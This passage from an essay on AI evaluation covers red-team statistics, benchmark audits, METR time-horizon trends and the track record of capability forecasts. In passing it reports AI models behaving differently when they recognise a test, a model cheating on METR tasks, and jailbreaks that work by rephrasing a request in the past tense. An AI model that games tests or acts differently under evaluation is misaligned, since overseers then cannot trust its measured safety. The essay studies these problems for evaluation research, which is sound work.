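At a 1% harm rate, Kaur calculates that finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. Both results point towards safety. A model with that harm rate should give about five harmful answers in 520, so a single one also favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven. The comparison is easy to misread as showing that passing a test could outweigh a discovered failure, and Kaur's paper mentions only later that a single harmful answer can point towards safety. On the separate question of whether the model can produce the harmful answer at all, Kaur agrees that one reproducible example outweighs any number of clean results.

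Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. In Kaur's comparison, it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list to lower the odds that much at the 0.1% harm rate. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. The team would have to try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on patients known to have the disease. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

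Publishing that figure would improve claims of the form "M1 cannot do X" more than adding prompts would. Like good forecasts, these claims would still be probabilities that depend on stated assumptions, not observations.

### When the test itself is wrong

The scores discussed so far have been accurate, and the difficulty has been what to infer from them. Scores can also be wrong. In 2026 OpenAI published audits of two programming benchmarks that developers use to track progress, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The research organisation Epoch AI reported a review of its own mathematics benchmark in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

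| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Share they found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a model often failed them | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks, with closer review of 286 that a filter flagged | 27.4% of the 731 by a largely automated review, 34.1% by human reviewers |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |

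The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified applies only to the problems OpenAI checked, which it chose because it expected to find faults in them. That is 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. Typically, the faulty tests required a detail the problem had never mentioned, such as a function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

Other faults raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original solution or specific wording for at least some problems, so its training data must have included them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized information from the software's release notes.

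OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to developers instead, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. By then, leading models had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, solving every sound task would give a model only 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

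Specialist mathematicians had written and vetted the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI said in a notice dated 11 May 2026 on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

Errors on this scale could reverse a safety decision. Suppose 60 of the 200 tasks in M1's test were broken, and M1 failed all 60 because the tests rejected its correct answers. M1 would then have solved 120 of the 140 sound tasks, or 86%, which is above the danger level of 85%. If the tests had instead accepted wrong answers from M1 on all 60, its score on the sound tasks would be 43%. The confidence interval of 53% to 67% around M1's score doesn't account for either kind of error, because it covers only chance variation in which tasks the testers picked.

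People who want to keep forecasts out of evaluations can reasonably reply that the auditors found these errors because the tests could be re-examined immediately. OpenAI could run o3 on the same problems 64 times, have at least six engineers read each problem it didn't reliably solve, and pick out the faulty ones. Epoch AI could correct its problems and score the models again. Nobody can examine the outcome of a forecast about M2 in this way until M2 exists.

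This is an advantage only if people use it. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers relied on the benchmark for a year and a half before the audit appeared. Outsiders could not have audited FrontierMath in the same way, because Epoch AI keeps almost all of its problems private to stop models from learning them. Forecasts based on a faulty benchmark will usually be faulty too. On balance, the audits support giving more weight to a test result than to a forecast if someone has re-examined the result, but not much more if nobody has.

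### From the test to actual use

Correcting every faulty task would still leave the question of external validity. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in testing and in the real world the "evaluation gap", and they give three reasons for it:

- Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. In multiple-choice tests, for instance, a model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut.
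- Good scores do not reliably predict behaviour in use. In one experiment, models that researchers had trained to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.
- Testers cannot foresee every way in which a model might fail. Some models that refuse a harmful request will comply if the user puts it in the past tense.

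Kaur states the same problem as a short proof. A model might give harmful answers to only one type of prompt. If the test almost never includes that type and real users send it constantly, the model can pass a test of any size and still do harm most of the time. A clean test result therefore puts no limit on harm in use unless the assessor assumes some connection between the test prompts and real ones. Kaur compared two well-known sets of red-teaming prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, and the test-writers were trying to imitate attackers. There seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

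Models can also weaken the connection by behaving differently when they recognise a test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. Developers can look for signs of this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam remarks, in safety evaluations and in real use, that it may be taking a test. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, though a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

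Economic benchmarks may be less useful than they seem for finding out whether test scores carry over to real work, because their scores can largely be predicted from other benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard, including four "economic" ones designed to imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. For each economic benchmark, Zhu predicted the scores of 96 versions of AI models from their scores on the other 11. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the economic scores, and a more detailed summary accounted for 81%.

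That is good evidence that a model which does well on some tests will do well on others, including rather different ones. Part of the agreement may come from newer models doing better at everything, since release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor that Zhu extracted from the scores. Zhu explicitly excludes economic results, so the study doesn't show that any of the tests predict them. It also leaves open whether the scores would predict performance on independently assessed professional tasks.

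*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares two sets of predictions about the share of work tasks on which AI could save people time with the share for which people were making significant use of Anthropic's model Claude. In every major group of occupations, predicted usefulness exceeded actual use. The paper interprets this gap as unused potential, but the predictions may instead overstate what AI can do in a real job. Usage figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

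"M1 will be safe in use" is still easier to check than "M2 will be safe", because an assessor of M1 has the right model and can try it on new tasks whenever a doubt arises. But both claims depend on an assumption that no test of M1 has checked, and there is considerable evidence against that assumption for the claim about use.

### What would settle the point

The dispute is partly about words, and agreeing on a definition could settle that part. The rest is empirical. If claims about how existing models will behave in use prove much more accurate than claims about their successors, there is a good case for drawing the line between M1 and M2. If the two kinds of claim are wrong about equally often, the line is in the wrong place.

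OpenAI has begun to collect the first half of that evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take real conversations with earlier models, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. This gives a predicted rate of misbehavior, which they can compare with the rate measured the same way after release. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI tested the method on four models using about 1.3 million conversations, and for GPT-5.4 it fixed its predictions before looking at any data from the model's real use. The method produces both an evaluation of an existing model and a registered forecast that resolves within weeks or months.

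Outsiders may be able to do something similar. OpenAI repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, checked the predictions against its private data and called them "surprisingly accurate". OpenAI was judging its own method, and others cannot check that judgment without the private data.

The method is also better suited to common misbehaviour than to catastrophic misuse. If an act never occurred in a million independent simulated conversations, the rule of three would put its rate below about 3 in a million, which is far stricter than any of the tests Kaur reviewed. But past conversations may contain no examples of catastrophic misuse, because someone planning to use a new model for something no earlier model could do would have had little reason to try it before.

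To complete the comparison, developers would have to predict the same quantity for the model they are about to release (M1) and for its successor (M2). Suppose that over ten releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour for the finished model were usually within a factor of two of the rates in use, while the predictions for the next model were usually off by a factor of ten. That would justify separate standards for the two kinds of prediction, and perhaps excluding the second. If both were usually off by a factor of five, anyone who excluded forecasts about M2 as unreliable would also have to exclude assurances about M1's safety in use.

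Claims that a model cannot do something need a different check. Each developer could record what it said its model could not do and how hard its testers had tried, and independent teams could spend the next year trying to disprove those claims. Chan's prediction evaluations could supply quicker results on ordinary tasks. For models that have been on the market for a year or more, much of the work may already be done, because users and researchers have had time to find better ways of getting results from them. Someone would only have to review the old safety reports and count how many of the "cannot" claims still hold.

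## Whether the measurements can support an extrapolation

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs past measurements that mean the same thing for old and new models. METR's time horizons are probably the best-known series of this kind for AI. Building a forecast from them step by step shows where it could go wrong.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, though people sometimes interpret the time horizon that way.

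### From timed tasks to a trend

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in a paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It has four steps:

1. Time people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 software and research tasks. The shortest took seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest took about 30 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked a successful timed attempt.
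2. Run each model about eight times on every task and score each run automatically as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, fit a curve of success against the logarithm of task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. Plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line.

The curve in step 3 is logistic:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

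Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two values give a β of about 1, so the odds of success are roughly 59 divided by the task's length in minutes. On a four-hour task, the odds are about 59 to 240, or roughly a 20% chance of success.

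The line in step 4 is:

log h = a + b × (release date), so the doubling time is (log 2)/b

For models released from 2019 to early 2025, the estimated doubling time of the horizons was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't assume exponential growth, and they do not challenge the finding that growth was exponential.

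### Errors in level and errors in slope

Much of the doubt about time horizons concerns their level. When METR had people work on issues from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A horizon of one hour based on contractors' times might therefore be a few minutes if based on the times of people who know the project.

An error in measured time horizons shifts a forecast's date by less than the size of the error suggests, as long as every model's horizon is off by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, using a doubling time of 218 days, and reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) after 4.8 years. Halving every horizon would delay that date by only 0.6 years, and even an 18-fold error would move it by about two and a half years. Doubling the doubling time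 would delay it by 4.8 years.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether models improve at different rates on tidy and messy tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, but models improved at similar rates on the messier and the tidier tasks. This is only partly reassuring, because no task had more than 8 of the features, and they think that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

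An error that varies with task length is more serious, because it bends the line. Nguyen and Fithian found one when they reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f, that the data could shape:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the system's ability. The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The revised model predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures tried, though some of the differences were small compared with the noise.

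The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new estimates nearly coincide, so the recent part of the trend changes little. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than the present ones. If 200-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than 40-hour ones, a model that reached 40 hours would need little further improvement to reach 200. A developer who had set its danger level at 100 hours would then pass it far sooner than the trend implied.

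The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) notes that METR's original tasks all involved software engineering or research, while AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. It extends the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, though the data for many of them are less robust. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to AI success in understanding video. In a field like that, a time horizon has little meaning, and its trend is an even weaker basis for extrapolation.

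### One forecast, four doubling times

The slope also depends on which models the forecaster includes. Suppose someone had wanted to forecast the best time horizon on 5 February 2026, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out on 24 February 2025. That is 346 days. METR's revised test gives the starting model a horizon of 60 minutes, so the forecast is:

60 minutes × 2^(346/doubling time)

Besides their main estimate, Kwa and colleagues offered a shorter doubling time based only on models from 2024. When METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of its test in January, it gave two more doubling times, one for models since 2023 and one for models since 2024.

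| Models in the fit | Published | Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 212 days | 3.1 hours |
| 2024 only | March 2025 | 104 days | 10 hours |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 15 hours |

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measured its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

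The two fits from January 2026 include models released during the 346 days, so they can't count as forecasts made at the start. The main estimate from March 2025 was far too slow. Its confidence interval of 171 to 249 days implies a forecast of 2.6 to 4.1 hours. The alternative estimate from March 2025 came close, but Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in the recent trend because it was based on so few models. They warned that extrapolating from an early version of the short series would not be robust.

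Kwa and colleagues had good reason for caution. Developers had recently begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, which they thought could either speed up the trend further or be a one-time gain. On balance, they expected it to raise the growth rate. A confidence interval around the 212-day line doesn't reflect that judgement, because it assumes the trend continues unchanged. They acknowledged this limitation in their own projection of a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, and attributed most of their uncertainty to changes in the trend and to how well the tasks represent real work.

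METR corrected its calculations in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The starting value of 60 minutes was calculated before the correction and the final value after it, so they are not strictly comparable. A 20% change is about a third of a doubling, too small to explain why the 212-day forecast missed by nearly two doublings. But the forecasts of 10 and 15 hours each missed by less than a third of a doubling, so this evidence can't show which was better, especially as METR's range for Opus 4.6 extended to about 60 hours.

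The choice of fit matters more as the forecast gets longer. In March 2025, a forecaster could have taken a doubling time of either 212 days or 104 days from the same paper. Over three years, the first multiplies the horizon by about 36 and the second by about 1,500, a roughly 40-fold difference.

### Running out of tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, testers need tasks near that length, including many that the model fails. METR has few tasks of 16 hours or more. Suppose a test has only five tasks of about 20 hours, and β is 1. A model's estimated horizon would be about 13 hours if it solved two of the five, 30 hours if it solved three, and 80 hours if it solved four. Results on shorter tasks make the estimate somewhat more stable, but only if the curve keeps its shape at longer lengths, where there are few tasks to check it against.

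METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, extends the trend to tasks of a working week, month and year. Like METR, it leaves models above 16 hours out of the fit. Excluding them is sensible for each model but can distort the trend. If models scatter around a true trend that has reached 16 hours, the fit drops those above the line and keeps those below it, so its slope is too shallow at the point where the forecast begins.

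*The Customer Is the Builder* computes its uncertainty bands by resampling the models 10,000 times, and acknowledges that the bands leave out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks. This omission is large because, in Kwa and colleagues' own projection, the choice of tasks and the variation between runs contributed most of the statistical uncertainty.

Cheating makes the ceiling harder to measure. In June 2026, METR gave three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 8 honest successes, 6 cheats and 6 failures. Its success rate is 70% if cheats count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if the testers discard them. The same attempts can therefore put the 50% horizon above or below that length.

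METR posts its latest measurements on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which still used version 1.1 of the test in August. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, describe the chart as ending with Claude Mythos in May. Forecasters extending the trend must now start either from newer models that the test can't measure well or from older models that it can.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but they require far more human work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. A 40-hour task would therefore take 160 hours of skilled work, and a hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, more than six times the 2,529 hours of human attempts behind the original paper. Kwa and colleagues add that people would often have to grade realistic long tasks by hand.

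### Gaps in the record and a change of ruler

Problems in one series would matter less if forecasters had several others to compare it with. To check whether they do, Costa audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with openly published weights. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems for their relevance, so its percentages describe this sample, not AI models in general.

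Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, had no compute estimate. An outsider who wants to know what four times the compute will do for M2 therefore has seven points, mostly from the same period. Algorithms and data also improved over those years, so the outsider cannot use these points to separate their effects from that of compute.

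The record also depends heavily on METR. Of 71 quantitative events, such as benchmark results and field experiments, 52 (73%) came from its time-horizon programme. An error in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. Costa does not blame METR for this and credits its documentation with making the audit possible.

METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 of its test is a rare chance to see how changing a test affects the trend it measures. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The others were no longer publicly available, would have needed substantial changes to the software around them, or were too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests little had changed.

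Costa compared the two versions for seven systems by fitting:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

If the new test made every horizon, say, 20% longer, β would be 1 and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa found a β of 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Five doublings on the old scale, a 32-fold increase, would then be about six doublings on the new one, or 65-fold. A doubling time of 212 days would fall to about 176, even though no model had changed. METR's finding is compatible with this, because the interval for each model is too wide to rule out a moderate stretching of the whole scale.

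Seven systems are too few to be sure about the stretching. Costa calculates that a comparison of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared systems. The fit also treats the old horizons as exact. Forecasters who combine results from the two versions can therefore convert between them only roughly.

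### Linking many benchmarks together

Researchers at Epoch AI have tried to reduce the dependence on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors. The formula is:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

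This makes it possible to compare models that were never scored on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, model B scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, A is 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and B is 3 units above it. B is also 1 unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so the two benchmarks are 4 units apart. C is 1 unit above the hard benchmark's difficulty and therefore 4 units above A. Only B connects A and C, which is why Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

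They found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 stood at 2.65, and extending the line gave about 4.4 by October 2028. To make that number meaningful, they converted it into a time horizon:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The forecast for October 2028 was a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Converting scores to horizons magnifies small errors. A difference of 0.1 in the score, less than the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, changes the horizon by about 45%. The rounded score of 4.4 converts to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published 17 weeks therefore seems to count every hour of the week and to rest on a slightly higher score. Any comparison with METR's 167-hour working month has to allow for this.

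The scale draws on many sources, but Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to weeks using only METR's horizons. A forecast in weeks is therefore subject to the limits of METR's tasks, and no model had a measured horizon anywhere near 17 weeks.

Ho and colleagues also ran a backtest from a date chosen to be hard on the method. A line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024 came out slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they searched the whole series for a change of pace, they found one in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Over three years, the difference between those slopes is a factor of about 40 in the time horizon, as it was with METR's two doubling times. Combining benchmarks makes the past trend longer and less dependent on one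 test, but forecasters still can't use it to predict when the pace will next change.

The method may help people notice an acceleration in AI progress sooner. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no change in pace, so Ho and colleagues recommend it as a prompt for further investigation.

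A single capability number doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak, which is a drawback for safety assessments. Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall capability, and worse on one that required understanding images. A model could similarly be much better at hacking than its overall number indicates. The scale also has the faults of the benchmarks it is built from, including broken questions, and it probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far.

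### Data that would settle the point

The most useful addition would be a set of anchor systems, which are models that testers run on every new version of a test. About 31 anchors spread across the range of ability would probably let Costa's method detect a 10% stretching of the scale. METR could not re-test some of its older models because the developers had withdrawn them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Measuring the time horizons of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample would also raise the number of systems with both a compute figure and a time horizon from 7 to 42. Open-weight models would help less with the longest tasks if they lag behind the best closed models.

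A second organisation would also have to build its own long tasks and time people on them. If its doubling time for the same models agreed with METR's, the trend would be much less likely to come from METR's tasks. If one organisation found a doubling time of 90 days and the other 200, a forecast would mean little unless readers knew which test it was based on. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding this kind of work outside the AI companies and strictly controlling access to the test questions, because models often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years.

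Forecasters would need to decide in advance which models to include and how to handle cheating, since either choice can change the result by more than the published confidence interval allows for. If trends fitted under these rules kept predicting the next generation of models correctly, even when the test changed, assessors would have good reason to count short extrapolations as evidence. If the slope kept changing with the test or the choice of models, they would do better to report several extrapolations and plan for the fastest.

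M1's developer could start on this without waiting for anyone else, because it knows how much computing power it used and can keep its old models and run them on the 200 tasks whenever it revises the set. Outsiders could check its forecast for M2 only if the developer published those results.

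## How past forecasts of AI capabilities have fared

Anyone who wants to know whether forecasts deserve weight can look at how earlier ones turned out. Few forecasts of AI capabilities have had a date, a stated value and a clear way to compare them with events. Most of those that did come from five projects:

- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI and other threats. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", who have excellent records on questions about world politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve.
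- Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest about where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.
- Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, extrapolated scores on three benchmarks to January 2026.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI might advance from 2025 through 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compare its early predictions with events.
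- The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Two rounds contain forecasts for 2026 that events have already tested: the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

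On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Judgement | AI reaches gold level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% likely | Yes, July 2025 | Brier score 0.95 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Judgement | Same | 8.6% likely | Yes | Brier score 0.84 |
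| AI Digest survey, about end of 2024 | Judgement | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| Same survey | Judgement | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Same survey | Judgement | Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Same survey | Judgement | OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| Same survey | Judgement | FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low |
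| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | Extrapolation | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Extrapolation | Cybench | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Extrapolation | RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Scenario | Pace of measured progress | 100% | About 65%, later revised to 75% | 1.3 to 1.5 times too fast |
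| Panel experts, late 2025 | Judgement | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | At least 19 points too low |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Judgement | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Still open |

The outcomes for Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts are the end-of-2025 scores that Epoch AI used for the survey.

### Experts and benchmark scores

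The tournament forecasters badly underestimated AI progress. Besides the olympiad question, they predicted scores on three benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, the superforecasters gave the four outcomes that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and the domain experts gave them 24.6%. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four outcomes would happen. But the same progress in language models led to all four, so it is fairer to count them as closer to one large surprise than to four.

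The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected renewable hydrogen to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did, and superforecasters' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the actual amount. The lesson that progress will be faster than forecasters expect therefore comes from AI in these years, and nobody knows how long it will hold.

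The later panel made the same kind of error. In November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved those three and two more. The 2026 forecast was still wrong, because it was about the measured score, but it was off by only three problems.

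In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best value when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, which is what a doubling time of seven months would give over the remaining 8.4 months:

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

Whether or not the experts reasoned this way, their forecast matched a trend that already looked slow. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours for the whole year.

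The AI Digest respondents did much better. Their median forecast beat a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, although only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where it was off by 7 points rather than 9. They had an easier task than the tournament forecasters because they were forecasting only a year ahead. They were also an unusual group, since 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

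Some of the forecasters' accuracy was luck. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25% while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before o3 appeared was about 30% below the final value, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because it mixed forecasts from both periods.

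The respondents could also give 80% ranges. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained the outcome, but only 70% of those for Cybench did. Some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high hacking scores, for fear of attracting scrutiny. This would have affected the published score but not any model's ability, so a safety assessor would need to know which of the two the forecaster was predicting.

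Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified plausibly account for much of the 7-point overestimate on that benchmark, so even this error may not mean that models improved more slowly than people expected. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's audit later found faults in at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 84%, which is below the forecast of 88% and not far above the outcome of 80.9%. Models have solved some of the faulty problems too, so 84% isn't a strict ceiling.

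### Extrapolation against judgement

Pimpale and colleagues made their forecasts without asking anyone for an opinion. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. As in chess, a model's Elo rating depends on which opponents it beats. The method had three steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date: rating = c × date + d.
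2. Fit an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score, using all the models: score = σ(e × rating + f).
3. Use the line to find the rating expected in January 2026, and the curve to convert that rating into a score.

An intermediate rating is useful because many models have one, while few have a score on any particular agent benchmark. Forecasters who use it also don't need to know how much compute a model's training used, a figure developers often keep secret.

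Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after backtesting six on 38 models and six older benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical errors for the best models (root mean square, in percentage points) were:

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
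|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined score from other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The real forecasts used the Elo method, even though it came second, because almost all leading models had an Elo rating and many lacked the other scores. They missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 on Cybench, a root-mean-square error of about 12, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. That is decent for forecasts made 11 months ahead, since some backtest periods lasted only two months. Two benchmarks are too few to show how quickly the error grows with time.

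The method did worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. They warned that this forecast might be too low, because METR had not tried very hard to elicit the models' best performance. AI passed that score before the end of 2025, a year early but within the range. The range of nearly eight years reflected their uncertainty, but it also made the forecast hard to prove wrong.

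The survey and the extrapolation covered the same three benchmarks at almost the same time, so they offer a rare direct comparison. Neither was clearly better, since the extrapolation was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but the survey was much closer on RE-Bench. Respondents could look at trends before answering, so a survey like this partly measures how well people extrapolate.

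Assumptions about elicitation mattered more than the choice between the two methods. For SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues also forecast a score of 54% with their own simple set-up, 33 points below their forecast for the best public set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62% with the best one. The published outcome of 80.9% can't be used to check the 54% forecast, which would require running the newer models with the same simple set-up.

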